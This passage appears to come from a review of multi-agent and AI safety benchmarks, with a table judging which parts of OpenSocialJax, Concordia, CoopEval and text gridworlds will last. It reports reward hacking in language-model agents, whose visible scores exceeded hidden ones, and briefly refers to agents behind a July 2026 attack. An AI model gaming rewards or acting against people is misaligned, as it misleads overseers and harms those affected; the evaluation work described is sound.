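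Two groups reused these designs for language models in 2026. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes experiments in five of the worlds, where agents had to learn from experience what was dangerous. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted all nine worlds into text and tested four models. In the shortcut world, every model's visible score was well above its hidden score. Training smaller models on the visible score widened such gaps.

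The designs were still usable, but the scores could now mean something different. In another environment, a good hidden score is supposed to show that an agent does not resist being switched off. One model scored very well because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect and walked into it. Moving an environment to a new kind of agent therefore requires checking why agents get their scores, as well as whether the software runs.

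The same rules suggest how to treat some current benchmarks. The entries in this table are judgements about what will last.

| Benchmark | Likely to last | Likely to date quickly | Reason to redesign it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSocialJax | Rules that agents must discover, and the check for a dilemma | Ranking of eight models | Deployed agents routinely send one another messages |
| Concordia contest | Hidden scenarios with unfamiliar partners | Code built around Gemma 2 | A newer model with a simple prompt beats the winning entry |
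| CoopEval | Proof about the four mechanisms | Scores of six models | Deployed agents keep learning between games |
| Text gridworlds | The gap between visible and hidden scores | Results for four models | Models recognise the published worlds |

The condition for OpenSocialJax has probably already been met, because the OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 attack exchanged messages. A version that lets agents send messages would therefore be more informative than another round of rankings. For the Concordia contest, an easy test would be to run a current model with the organisers' baseline prompt through the 14 final scenarios and compare its score with the winner's. If it scored much higher, there would be little reason to keep refining code for Gemma 2, but the scenarios could still be worth using.

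Most of these benchmarks also test models whose weights stay fixed. If companies deploy agents that keep learning from one another, the older experiments on learning agents will become more relevant again. Researchers could measure how much the current results depend on fixed weights by running a small trial that keeps the same rules and partners but lets two language models continue training between games.
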